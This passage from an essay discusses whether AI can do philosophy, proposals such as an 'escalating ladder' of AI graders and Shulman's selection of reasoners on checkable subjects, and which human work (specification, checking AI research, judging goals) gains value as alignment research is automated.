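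In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai asks why almost nobody else is working on AI's philosophical competence, even as other areas of AI safety attract more money and talent. The problem is therefore extremely neglected, but its tractability is much less clear, since he also says that he is not making much progress on it alone.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought by Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. It gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. It rates current models below philosophy PhD students and above most undergraduates. Evolution did not select humans for true philosophical beliefs, but general intelligence let them make some progress in philosophy, and AI might become good at it in the same way.

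The essay also describes two ways to deliberately make AI better at philosophy. In one, the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and the method relies on this. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this may stop being true at some level, and that excellent reasoners who start from different intuitions may never agree.

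The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several very capable systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the system that did best the philosophical questions.

Shulman's plan assumes that good methods carry over from checkable subjects to philosophy, which Wei Dai doubts. The ladder has the same weakness as AI safety assessments, because an early error in judging good reasoning could pass from one generation to the next. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting the answers on which different systems agree. That helps only if the systems are independent, and systems that learned from the same human writing may share its mistakes.

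Researchers could test part of this disagreement with questions that were once philosophical and later received a precise answer. For example, they could train a model only on texts written before 1936, ask it what a computation is, and see whether its answer resembles Turing's definition. If models better at mathematics also did better on a range of such questions, that would support Shulman's plan. But this result would not settle questions about morality, where people may never agree on what counts as success.

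### Which human work gains value

The three positions lead to different advice about what people should do now.

| Human work | If AI can take over most research | If plausible errors get through | If AI's philosophy lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems that someone has already stated | Loses value | Loses value | Loses value |
| Improving scores on existing benchmarks | Loses value | Loses value | Loses value |
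| Finding questions, definitions and better tests | Gains value until AI can do it | Gains a lot | Gains value |
| Checking AI's research | Gains value before the handover | Gains the most | Gains value |
| Judging which goals AI should serve | Can partly wait | Gains value | Gains the most |

Specification becomes more valuable when AI can do research, because it determines how useful AI's labour is. Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that companies will automate alignment experiments anyway, since these need mostly the same skills as research to make AI more capable. Safety funders therefore have little reason to speed this up. Deciding what the experiments should measure is harder to automate, because there is no reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt thinks it would probably be good to help AI do such conceptual work too, for instance by collecting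 training data or building benchmarks, but warns that this could also contribute to dangerous technologies.

People who want to hand research to AI and people who want to solve foundational problems first both have an interest in good definitions. A good definition can make part of a vague safety question precise enough for AI to work on without anyone having to trust the AI. If the definition is wrong, AI will produce a correct proof of something that does not matter, so people who can notice this become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce.

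People who check AI's research will spend less time reading proofs line by line and more time on what computers cannot confirm, such as whether a benchmark actually measures honesty or whether ten studies share one faulty assumption. Feng and colleagues point out that only a few experts can judge the novelty and significance of most new mathematics. Alignment is a much smaller field than mathematics, so its experienced researchers could soon spend most of their time reviewing AI's work unless others learn to do it.

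People can postpone some judgements about goals if AI becomes a good philosophical adviser before they have to make irreversible decisions. Even then, people would have to decide whether to take its advice. One reader of *Can AI do philosophy?* predicted that a superintelligent AI will reject moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and that realist philosophers will refuse to believe the AI.

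Which problem an individual theorist should choose now depends largely on how precisely they can state it. A theorist with an exact conjecture can spend a few thousand dollars on AI proof attempts before working on it for a year themselves. If the problem is still vague, they have more reason than before to try to make it exact, because an answer might then take weeks instead of decades.
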